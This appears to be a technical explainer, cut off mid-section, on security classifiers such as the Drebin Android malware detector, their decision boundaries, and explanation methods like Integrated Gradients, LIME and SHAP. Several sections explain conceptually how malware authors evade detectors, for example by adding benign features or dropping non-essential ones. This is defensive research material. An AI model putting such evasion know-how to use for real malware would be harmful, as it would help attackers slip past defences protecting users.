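# Explainability and causal inference for understanding the decision boundaries of security classifiers

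## Security classifiers, their decision boundaries and the inputs built to cross them

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an input as malicious or benign. The input may be a program file, a flow of network traffic, an email or a prompt to a language model. Unlike in most other uses of machine learning, some of the people who supply the inputs want the model to fail. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The most important case in practice is evasion, in which a classifier in use labels a malicious input as benign.

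Explainability methods and causal inference both help people understand a security classifier's decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which its label changes. Explainability methods explain a decision in terms people can read, usually by listing the input features that contributed most to it. Causal inference tests these explanations by setting one feature to a chosen value, leaving the others unchanged, and checking whether the decision changes.

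### From an app to a label

Drebin is a detector of Android malware, simple enough to work through by hand. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, designed it to run on a phone. It relies on static analysis, which means that it reads an app's files without running the app. (Dynamic analysis, the alternative, runs the program in a sealed environment and watches what it does. That reveals more, but Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, note that it is costly and hard to scale.)

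Drebin extracts eight sets of text strings from each Android app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, the names of its components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the code: calls that require a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls common in malware, and network addresses. Drebin extracted about 545,000 different strings from 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps.

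Each string then becomes one position in a very long list of zeros and ones, with a 1 where the app contains the string. That list is the feature vector, and the procedure that produces it is the feature mapping. The mapping discards a lot of information about the app. For example, the vector records that an app may send text messages, but not how many it sends, to whom, or whether the user asked for them.

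The last step is a linear support vector machine, which gives every feature a weight. Training sets the weights so that a flat surface separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of the features it contains and comparing the sum with a threshold. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, write the same model as f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the feature vector, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. An app counts as malware if f(x) is 0 or more, so the threshold on the weighted sum is −b.

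Here is a toy version with three features. SEND_SMS, the permission to send text messages, has a weight of +2.0. A suspicious network address has +1.5. READ_PHONE_STATE, the permission to read details of the phone and its connection, has +1.0. The bias is -2.0. An app with all three scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 - 2.0 = 2.5, which is malware. With only three features there are eight possible apps, and one table holds everything the detector can ever do:

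| Features present | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.5 | Malware |
| SEND_SMS and the address | 1.5 | Malware |
| SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE | 1.0 | Malware |
| The address and READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.5 | Malware |
| SEND_SMS only | 0.0 | Malware |
| The address only | -0.5 | Benign |
| READ_PHONE_STATE only | -1.0 | Benign |
| None | -2.0 | Benign |

The real detector works the same way but has more features and smaller weights. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends expensive text messages at the victim's cost, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues list SEND_SMS (weight 0.84) and READ_PHONE_STATE (weight 0.50) among the top five features.

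The features used by Drebin, a detector from 2014, are still in wide use. According to *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection over time, they have become the standard representation for Android malware, and the dataset *LAMDA* (2025) applies them to more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. A model trained on these features goes out of date much faster than the features do. In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on Drebin-style features of apps from 2013. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 90.0 out of 100 on apps from 2014, 43.9 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 33.3 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Retraining helps a good deal. A method by Chen, Ding and Wagner that learns from 400 newly labelled apps every month scored 70.5 in the last period. A well-placed decision boundary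 can therefore become wrong within a few years, even if nobody has studied the model in order to beat it.

### The boundary, the threshold and the false alarms

In the toy detector, the boundary is the set of points where the three weighted features add up to 2.0. If each feature is an axis, the eight apps are the corners of a cube and the boundary is a flat plane that cuts through it. One corner, the app with SEND_SMS alone, lies on the plane. More complex models have curved boundaries with no short formula, which causes most of the difficulty in explaining them.

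Changing the threshold shifts the plane without tilting it. Suppose the operator of the toy detector wants fewer false alarms and raises the threshold from 0 to 0.75. The detector now classifies the two apps in the table with scores of 0.0 and 0.5 as benign. The weights stay the same, and so would a list of the features that contributed to either score.

Because the threshold can be moved, a detection rate is nearly useless on its own. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier labels malicious, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it labels malicious. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, and a model that flags everything detects 100% of malware. Researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, or plot one against the other for every threshold (the ROC curve). Drebin detected 94% of malware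 at a false-positive rate of 1%. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.48% at the same false-positive rate on a wider mix of files, for a model built from many small decision trees.

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues considered Drebin's 1% false-positive rate low because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012. The same rate is too high for an app store or a company network. If 10 of 10,000 apps are malicious, Drebin catches about nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, one of ten common errors that Arp, Quiring and colleagues found in their review of security papers, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024). Another is choosing the threshold on the test data, which makes the model look better than it will be in use. Joyce and colleagues note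 that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

A high average score can also hide poor performance on some kinds of files. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 evasive malicious files, which none of about 70 antivirus products had detected at first. Their general model scored 0.997 out of 1 on the ordinary test files but 0.57 on the evasive ones, using a measure that combines detection with the accuracy of alarms (the area under the precision-recall curve). Part of the drop occurs because this measure falls when malicious files are scarce, as they were in the evasive test. But the model scored 0.90 in a similar test where the malicious files came from families new to it and were even scarcer, so most of the drop must come from the evasive files themselves.

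In ordinary geometry, an app's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the toy app with all three features, that is 2.5 divided by the square root of 7.25, or about 0.93. The nearest point on the boundary has the values 0.31, 0.48 and 0.66 for the three features, but a real app either has a feature or lacks it. Such a point is an off-manifold input, a combination of feature values that no real file would have. For features that are either present or absent, counting how many must change is more sensible, as Melis and colleagues do. Removing any one feature leaves the toy app with a score of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, which is still malware. Removing SEND_SMS and either of the others makes it benign, so the app is two changes from the boundary.

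### What an adversary can change

Both measures treat every feature as equally easy to change, which is far from true for software. Adding a feature is usually easy, since an app can request a permission it never uses without affecting what it already does, but removing one is risky because the malware may need it. For this reason, Melis and colleagues allow their simulated adversary only to add features. The same asymmetry holds for Windows programs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, observe that ready-made tools can add sections to a program file, while removing the system functions it imports requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have.

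Adding features to an app cannot evade the toy detector, because all three weights are positive and each addition raises the score. Real models also have negative weights. A fourth feature might be a harmless permission, common in benign apps, with a weight of -3.0. If the malicious app requests that permission and never uses it, its score drops from 2.5 to -0.5 and its label changes to "benign", although its behavior is the same. Drebin (2014) acknowledged that an attacker might lower the score by adding benign features to a malicious app.

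Suppose the malware in the three-feature example makes money by sending premium text messages, and its author tries to evade detection by removing features. The author can move the server to a new address and can probably do without the phone's details, but SEND_SMS has to stay because the scheme earns nothing without it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if an adversary cannot change it on its own without destroying the malicious function. With the other two features removed, the app scores exactly 0.0, which is just enough for it to be still classified as malware. It would have evaded detection if the operator had set the threshold at 0.1. SEND_SMS would not be conserved for spyware that sends stolen data over the internet, so whether a feature is conserved depends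 on what the malware is for and cannot be determined from the classifier's weights.

A robust classifier keeps the right label under every change an adversary is allowed to make. Gimenez and colleagues define this precisely. Given the set of transformations available to the adversary, a detector is robust if, whenever a program scores at or above the threshold, every program those transformations can turn it into also does. The definition does not limit the size of the change. Research on images usually does, because an altered image such as a forged bank logo must still look like the bank's logo. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can add as much padding as it takes to evade detection.

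Classifiers take feature vectors as input, but adversaries have to deliver files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space of vectors from the problem space of real objects. The feature mapping turns an app into a vector, but it generally cannot be inverted. An adversary who has worked out which vector would be classified as benign still needs a program that produces it, and such a program may not exist.

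Tong and colleagues point out that adding an object to a PDF file makes the file bigger, so a feature vector that combines an extra object with a smaller file size may not describe any file that someone could build. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) shifted the features of attack traffic towards those of benign traffic, and had to rule out negative byte counts and fractional numbers of packets. The paper notes that passing this check still does not guarantee that a real attacker could produce the flow.

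Even when a suitable object exists, its feature vector rarely matches the intended one. Code inserted into an app brings along whatever it needs to run, and each of these additions may be a feature with its own weight. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the score. The altered object must also satisfy four constraints. It must be reachable through transformations available to the adversary, still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and retain its changes through any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

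Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive object can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists within the limits that real objects impose. If a complete search over vectors finds nothing, no evasive object exists, provided the search's limits were no tighter than the real ones. If the search finds a vector, a corresponding object may or may not exist. That uncertainty should give defenders little comfort, because in experiments on 170,000 apps the same researchers produced working apps that evaded both Drebin and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, taking a few minutes per app on average.

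### What the explanations are for

People most often want an explanation because they have to judge an alert. Drebin turns the features with the largest weights in the app into plain sentences about, for example, the host the app contacts. This helps with its typical false alarm, a benign app that sends text messages, reads sensitive data and does little else, because the user can consider whether the app is meant for texting. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, classifies 58% of the work it reviewed as serving this purpose. Only 14% of the cases included a study with users, so there is little evidence that the explanations help the people they are meant for.

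Developers need to know whether the model has learned malicious behaviour or a quirk of the dataset. Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained a Drebin-type model on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app markets, then examined the features that counted most towards "benign". One of the top five was the web address play.google.com, so the model had apparently learned which market an app came from. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable connection with malicious behaviour is called a shortcut. Measuring accuracy on the same dataset would not have exposed this one. Yet Nadeem and colleagues count only 22.3% of the literature as supporting model designers.

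The third reason, which is more speculative, is that an altered input may get its label in an unusual way. The padded app with the hypothetical fourth feature scored -0.5, the same as a benign app whose only feature is an odd network address, but its score is the sum of three strong signs of malware and one large negative contribution. If ordinary benign apps seldom have that combination, the explanation might reveal an adversarial input that the classifier mislabels. Adversaries can read explanations too, and Nadeem and colleagues count them as a separate group of users.

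In all three uses, it is easy to confuse what the model relies on, what makes something malicious, and what an adversary can change. SEND_SMS in the toy detector makes these hard to tell apart because the answers nearly coincide. The feature has the largest weight, the fraud depends on it, and the fraudster cannot drop it.

For other features, the answers differ. The model relied on play.google.com, which has nothing to do with malice and can be written into any app. GoldDream, a family of Trojans that steals data from phones, reports to a server whose hostname has the family's second-largest weight in Drebin, 0.93. That hostname is part of the crime, but its owner can replace it. Apps in the Gappusin family mainly download other malicious apps, which is plainly malicious, but Drebin found too few suspicious features in them and missed many.

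None of these models learned from direct evidence of what makes a program malicious. They learned from labels based on antivirus detections. Drebin's data labels an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Kamol and colleagues require four detections, and Joyce and colleagues require five from products with no known ties to each other. The weights of a linear model fully describe what the model uses to predict these labels. Finding out what makes a program malicious also requires knowing what the program does, and finding out what an adversary can change requires knowing what could be removed from the program without breaking it.

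## How feature attribution explains a single decision

A linear detector such as Drebin needs no separate explanation method, because its weights show how much each feature adds to the score. Neural networks and forests of decision trees have no single weight for each feature, so feature attribution provides a substitute for each individual decision. An attribution method takes a trained model f and an input x, and returns a number for each feature's contribution to the score of x. In malware detection, a positive number usually counts towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign".

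Some attribution methods measure the slope of the detector's score at the input. Others follow a path to the input from a neutral starting point, or fit a simple model to altered copies of the input. These methods give similar results on a linear detector, but two of them can rank the same app's features differently when the decision boundary is curved.

### The slope at the input

The simplest method, Gradient, takes the partial derivative of the score with respect to each feature:

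Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The partial derivative of the score with respect to feature i is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay the same. For the toy detector, f(x) = 2.0·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ + 1.0·x₃ − 2.0, the derivatives are the weights: 2.0 for SEND_SMS, 1.5 for the suspicious network address and 1.0 for READ_PHONE_STATE. They are the same for every app, even one with none of the three features. A real app contains only a tiny share of Drebin's half a million strings, so an explanation based on these derivatives would consist mostly of features the app lacks.

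Gradient×Input (often written with an asterisk) fixes this by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value:

Gradient×Inputᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The toy app with all three features gets attributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. These add up to 4.5, the difference between its score of 2.5 and an empty app's score of −2.0. An app without READ_PHONE_STATE gets 2.0, 1.5 and 0. Melis and colleagues prefer this method to Gradient for Android apps because only features that are present can receive an attribution. They also applied it to a support vector machine with a curved boundary. For one FakeInstaller app, SEND_SMS received 10.35% of the total relevance. LAUNCHER, a keyword for a component that loads when the app starts, received −8.89%, so it counted towards "benign".

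To see what goes wrong on a curved boundary, suppose that sending text messages is suspicious only in an app that also contacts the suspicious address. One score that behaves this way is

f(x) = 3·x₁·x₂ + x₃ − 2

An app with all three features scores 2.0 and counts as malware. If either SEND_SMS or the address is missing, the score drops to −1.0 and the app counts as benign. For the full app, Gradient×Input attributes 3.0 to SEND_SMS, 3.0 to the address and 1.0 to the third feature. These add up to 7.0, although the app scores only 4.0 higher than an empty app. The method counts the joint effect of SEND_SMS and the address twice, once for each feature.

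The opposite error occurs for an app with neither feature. Each feature's slope is zero, so both look irrelevant, yet adding both would raise the score by 3.0. A slope measures how fast the score changes right next to the input and doesn't show whether that rate changes further away.

Gradients can also be zero or close to it. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and 1, so obvious malware can have a gradient close to zero for every feature. The score of a forest of decision trees changes in steps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) instead estimates gradients numerically from the model's outputs to explain a tree-based detector of malicious changes to chip designs.

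### A path from a baseline

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, an input chosen to be neutral, and moves in a straight line to x. It adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program averages the slope at a few dozen evenly spaced points. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method cannot count an effect twice. In the curved example with a baseline of zeros, the slope for SEND_SMS is 3α along the path, which averages 1.5. The address also gets 1.5 and READ_PHONE_STATE gets 1.0, for a total of 4.0. The method also works for flattened scores, because the path crosses the region where the score was still rising. On a linear model the slope never changes, so with a baseline of zeros Integrated Gradients gives the same result as Gradient×Input.

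The drawback is that the path runs through inputs that cannot exist, such as an app with half a permission. The detector never receives these off-manifold inputs in training or in use, so its scores for them are more or less arbitrary. For example, replacing x₁ with x₁² in the curved detector leaves the score of every possible app unchanged, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. Yet Integrated Gradients now attributes 2.0 to SEND_SMS and 1.0 to the address, even though the two were tied before.

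Two related methods work backwards through the layers of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input features, keeping the total relevance the same in every layer. DeepLIFT similarly divides f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for x and a reference input x′, so its attributions also add up to that difference. Like the gradient methods, both are white-box methods, which need access to the network's internal parameters.

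### A neighbourhood of altered copies

Black-box methods need only the model's answers. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, typically by setting randomly chosen features to zero, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear surrogate model g, a simple stand-in that people can read, by minimising

Σⱼ π(zⱼ) · (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²

where zⱼ is the j-th copy and π(zⱼ) gives more weight to copies that resemble x. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

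The surrogate's coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood π covers. The full app in the curved example has only eight possible copies. If all eight have equal weight, the coefficients are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0. If π gives weight only to the app itself and the three copies that lack a single feature, they are 3.0, 3.0 and 1.0. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce the curve in either case. With equal weights, it predicts a score of 1.25 for the app being explained, whose true score is 2.0.

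LIME also alters features as if they were independent of each other, a weakness that Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*. Software features are seldom independent, so an altered copy of a program may call a function that sends text messages without having permission to send them.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a method for security applications that was meant to deal with both problems. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of K of them:

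f(x) ≈ Σⱼ πⱼ · (βⱼ·x + εⱼ), with j running from 1 to K

Each βⱼ is a set of coefficients, πⱼ is the weight of component j, and εⱼ is random noise. A further constraint, the fused lasso, pushes neighbouring features towards similar coefficients, which suits data such as program code, where adjacent instructions are related. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions start in compiled programs, and reported much higher fidelity to the model than with existing methods.

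On the curved toy detector, a mixture could hold one slope of 3.0 for SEND_SMS, which is right for apps that contact the address, and another of 0 for apps that don't. But the weights πⱼ are the same for every copy, so the formula does not show when each slope applies.

SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players. Here the features are the players and the model's score is the payout. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it changes the score when its turn comes:

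φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. There are n features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The unknown features still need values, and conditional and interventional SHAP fill them in differently, which changes the causal meaning of the result. In the curved example, with unknown features set to zero, SEND_SMS adds 3.0 in the three orders where the address comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its value is 1.5.

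With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so practical versions take shortcuts. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with a weighting π that makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. It usually uses a random sample of copies, so the result is an estimate.

The table gives the attributions for the full app under both versions of the curved detector, in the order SEND_SMS, address, READ_PHONE_STATE.

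| Method | With x₁ | With x₁² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 3.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 6.0, 3.0, 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| LIME, all eight copies equal | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 |
| LIME, nearest copies only | 3.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 1.0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 |

LIME and SHAP pass this test because setting features to zero in the toy example always produces another possible app, but in real data it often produces a combination of features that no app could have.

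The Shapley values in the table can also mislead a reader about the boundary because they are averages. The app scores 2.0, and removing SEND_SMS lowers its score to −1.0, so it is no longer classified as malware. Subtracting the Shapley value of SEND_SMS, 1.5, would give a score of 0.5, which is still malware. The Shapley value understates the drop because it includes the orders in which SEND_SMS comes before the address and adds nothing, although this app does contact the address. Gradient×Input gives the correct drop for removing SEND_SMS, but it predicts a drop of 6.0 for removing both SEND_SMS and the address, when the true drop is 3.0. None of these methods measures how many changes separate an input from the boundary.

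### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, LEMNA and SHAP on four neural networks that they rebuilt from earlier publications:

- Drebin+ detects Android malware from Drebin's features, using a network with two hidden layers.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features of the document's structure.
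- DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, up to about 520,000 of them per app.
- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code, so its two classes are "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" rather than "malicious" and "benign".

They first checked whether the choice of method matters. For each pair of methods, they computed the share of the top ten features that the two had in common (the top 50 for DAMD). The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every method produced a different top ten. In one piece of code with a buffer overflow, Integrated Gradients marked a call to wmemset as important evidence of the flaw. LIME instead highlighted a call to memmove and counted wmemset as evidence against a flaw. An analyst who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

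Warnecke and colleagues then defined criteria for choosing between the methods. Descriptive accuracy is the model's score for its original class c after deletion of the k features that the explanation ranks highest:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0), read off for class c

A good explanation identifies the features that matter, so the score should drop quickly as k grows. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the drop, and a smaller area is better.

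| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first on three systems and was 0.003 from first place on the fourth. On Drebin+, SHAP had twice the area of Integrated Gradients. LEMNA, the only one of the six methods designed for security, did worse than LIME on all four systems, which is hard to reconcile with its developers' results. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found features whose deletion made much difference.

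Sparsity measures how few features an explanation singles out. The researchers scaled the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and computed the share that falls within a distance r of zero. If that share is large even for small r, the explanation is sparse. The white-box methods did better on this measure too. The difference is most striking for one app of the GoldDream family, the data-stealing Trojan. Counting only attributions above 0.2, LRP marked 14 instructions for an analyst to look at, while LEMNA marked 2,048. A sparse explanation can still be wrong, since a method could pick out three irrelevant features.

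Completeness, in this study, means that a method produces a usable explanation for every input, not that its attributions add up. Black-box methods can fail because they need copies of the input on both sides of the boundary. In the linear toy detector, an app whose only feature is READ_PHONE_STATE is benign, and so is an app with no features at all. Every copy therefore has the same label, which leaves a regression on labels with nothing to fit. Real detectors have the same problem, since a few features make an app malicious and deleting features from a benign app rarely turns it into malware. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least 5% of the copies should fall in the opposite class, but only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ met that condition. For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros. This matters most for malware that a detector mislabels as benign, because an analyst who wants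 to know why it got through may find an empty explanation.

Stability is the overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same input. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP depend on randomly altered copies of the input, and none of them had an average overlap above 0.5 on any system. On DAMD, the overlap was between 0.007 and 0.040. The white-box methods scored a perfect 1.0, but only because they perform a fixed calculation. A method that always listed features in alphabetical order would also score 1.0.

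Explaining one Drebin+ decision on an ordinary processor took 0.008 seconds with Gradient or LRP, 0.03 with LIME, 0.11 with Integrated Gradients, 4.6 with LEMNA and 9.1 with SHAP. None of the six methods did well at resisting attacks on the explanation itself.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP where the network's parameters are available, and LIME otherwise. For people without access to the parameters, they also tried training a copy of the network on its predictions and explaining the copy. The ten features LRP ranked highest for the copies included about seven of its top ten for the original on Drebin+, and between five and six on Mimicus+. This overlap was greater than the black-box methods achieved, but an analyst would still be reading an explanation of a different model.

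### How the rankings have held up

Later research has confirmed that the methods disagree but has not settled which is best. Bhusal and colleagues supported the earlier ranking in 2023. They found that methods such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP in system logs, malware and adversarial images.

Two newer comparisons, both on network intrusion, reach different conclusions. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) examines a neural network that sorts intrusion alerts into important and irrelevant ones. Its faithfulness test replaces random groups of features with baseline values, then correlates each group's total attribution with the change in the model's output. A higher correlation means the attributions are more faithful to the model. Across 2,000 alerts,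 DeepLIFT averaged 0.756, LIME 0.421, SHAP 0.396 and Integrated Gradients 0.176. Integrated Gradients also agreed least with the features that security analysts had picked as important.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) used a similar correlation on four intrusion datasets. With a neural network as the classifier, SHAP averaged 0.63, Integrated Gradients 0.57, DeepLIFT 0.51 and LIME 0.28. SHAP ranked first, after ranking last in 2019.

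One possible reason is the number of features. Regression on randomly altered copies is much easier with the 41 features of NSL-KDD, one of these intrusion datasets, than with the hundreds of thousands in Drebin+. But the number of features can't be the only reason, because SHAP also did badly on Mimicus+, which has 135.

Inconsistent naming causes part of the confusion. The 2025 alert study computed its SHAP values with the program DeepExplainer. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) also used DeepExplainer, but reported the results as DeepLIFT because the program is an enhanced version of the DeepLIFT algorithm. In the alert study, DeepExplainer scored 0.396 and a separate implementation of DeepLIFT scored 0.756. A comparison of SHAP and DeepLIFT therefore means little without the name of the software and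 the baseline it used.

Arreche and Abdallah applied the 2019 criteria to LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on three intrusion datasets, and the results varied by dataset. One test checked whether changing the two features that an explanation ranked highest also changed the predicted class. With LRP, the class changed for 99% of denial-of-service flows in a dataset of real traffic, but for only 22% of those in NSL-KDD. White-box methods were also sometimes unstable. Explanations of a single flow never varied, but lists of the most important features across many flows overlapped by only 0.55 to 0.65 between runs on another dataset, CICIDS-2017.

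The gap in stability for single decisions has held up better than any other finding. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, ran each method with two random seeds on five datasets and compared the top ten features. The deterministic methods again scored 1.0. On PDF malware, LIME scored 0.116, SHAP 0.170 and LEMNA 0.381. The PDF data has 135 features, so two lists drawn at random would overlap by about 0.07 on average, only slightly below LIME's score. On phishing websites, with only 38 features, the three methods scored between 0.56 and 0.77.

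The ranking for sparsity has changed since 2019, though, when LEMNA was the least sparse method on average. Shreekumar and colleagues later found LEMNA the sparsest of all the methods on the three datasets where they could run it, and SHAP sparser than Integrated Gradients on four of five datasets. They don't explain the reversal, but their data were tables with 38 to 135 features, while LEMNA's worst results in 2019 came from sequences of code, where the fused lasso spreads relevance over neighbouring instructions.

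Speed also depends on the model. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, an explanation took 0.16 milliseconds with gradients, 1.10 with SHAP and 24.4 with LIME. SHAP was 22 times faster than LIME on this tree-based classifier, but roughly 300 times slower on Drebin+. Anyone who avoids SHAP because it is known to be slow may want to time it on their own model first.

### What a deletion test measures

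Most of these rankings rest on deletion tests, which remove or replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure the change in the classifier's score. A serious weakness of these tests is that they can create inputs unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Deleting features one by one from a PDF's feature vector may leave a document that has images but no pages. Replacing instructions in an Android app with "do nothing", as the DAMD test did, will probably leave a program that doesn't work. If the score falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or an arbitrary response to a strange input. An explanation could therefore do well because removing its top features triggers such a response, even if those features had little influence on the original decision.

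Changing the form of the test doesn't remove the problem. Shreekumar and colleagues used three versions, which randomised the top features, randomised all but the top features, or transplanted the top features into an input from another class. All three can produce inputs that no real file or flow would match, and they favoured different methods. The researchers' own system, XSEC, is a network that produces its prediction and explanation in the same pass. It came first on three of the five datasets when the test randomised all but the top features. Occlusion, which alters features and records how the output changes, came first when the test randomised the top features. This is unsurprising because occlusion measures almost the same thing as that test.

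One remedy is to delete the features from the whole dataset and retrain the model, so that it is tested on the same kind of inputs it was trained on. ROAR does this, and Arreche and Abdallah also left the top features out of both training and testing. On CICIDS-2017, removing the features that LRP ranked highest sometimes left accuracy unchanged or raised it. They suggest that the remaining features carried related information. If so, LRP may still have been right about the original model. Retraining produces a new model that can learn to use substitutes, so its accuracy shows whether a feature is needed to classify the dataset, not whether the original model relied on it.

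The other remedy is to keep the altered inputs realistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote rules that network traffic features must follow. For example, the longest packet in a flow cannot be shorter than the average one, and TCP flags must be zero in a flow that uses another protocol. They prove that if two models agree on every input that follows the rules, a method that queries the models only on such inputs gives the same explanation for both. A method that also uses inputs that break the rules can explain the two models differently, as Integrated Gradients did with the two versions of the curved toy detector. Likewise, if a deletion test of an explanation uses inputs that break the rules, its result can depend on model behaviour that will never occur in use.

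The rules made a large difference to LIME. The standard version's results overlapped perfectly between repeated runs in six of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. A version that drew its copies from realistic values and repaired violations averaged an overlap of 0.575 in the same six cases, so the perfect scores had depended on how LIME built its neighbourhood. LIME's faithfulness changed sign in five of the twelve combinations. For the neural network it averaged −0.07 instead of 0.28, so the features LIME ranked highest tended, if anything, to matter slightly less in the test. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when a real flow from near the decision threshold replaced the baseline of zeros, and DeepLIFT overtook it. SHAP hardly changed and still ranked first.

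The ranking based on these figures is provisional. The modified Integrated Gradients starts from a real flow, but points along its path can still break the rules. The faithfulness test replaces top features with their averages, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often those replacements break the rules too.

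## What it means for a feature to cause a decision

A deletion test is a causal experiment because the tester changes a feature and records what happens to the score. The meaning of the result depends on what counts as changing a feature, and versions of SHAP define this differently. For the same decision by the same model, one version can attribute 0.2 to a feature and another can attribute zero, and both can be correct because they measure different causal effects.

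### Seeing a value and setting it

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and chance. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Packing a program means compressing or encrypting its code so that it unpacks itself only when it runs. Malware authors use packing to hide code from static analysis, but makers of ordinary software use it too.

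- Z is 1 if the file is packed, which has a probability of 0.5.
- R is 1 if the file has a section with a name typical of packing tools. In this model R always equals Z.
- B is 1 if the file's bytes look random. B equals Z in 90% of files. In the other 10% it differs, for example because an unpacked program contains many compressed pictures.

Half of all files have B = 1, but 90% of files with R = 1 do, because all files with R = 1 are packed. In symbols, P(B=1) = 0.5 and P(B=1 | R=1) = 0.9.

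Now suppose someone renames a section in every file so that R is always 1. The rest of each file stays the same, so B is still 1 in only half of them. The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses this as P(B=1 | do(R=1)) = 0.5. It represents an intervention by replacing the equation for R with R = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. The ordinary conditional probability, P(B=1 | R=1) = 0.9, describes files that already had R = 1 before the renaming.

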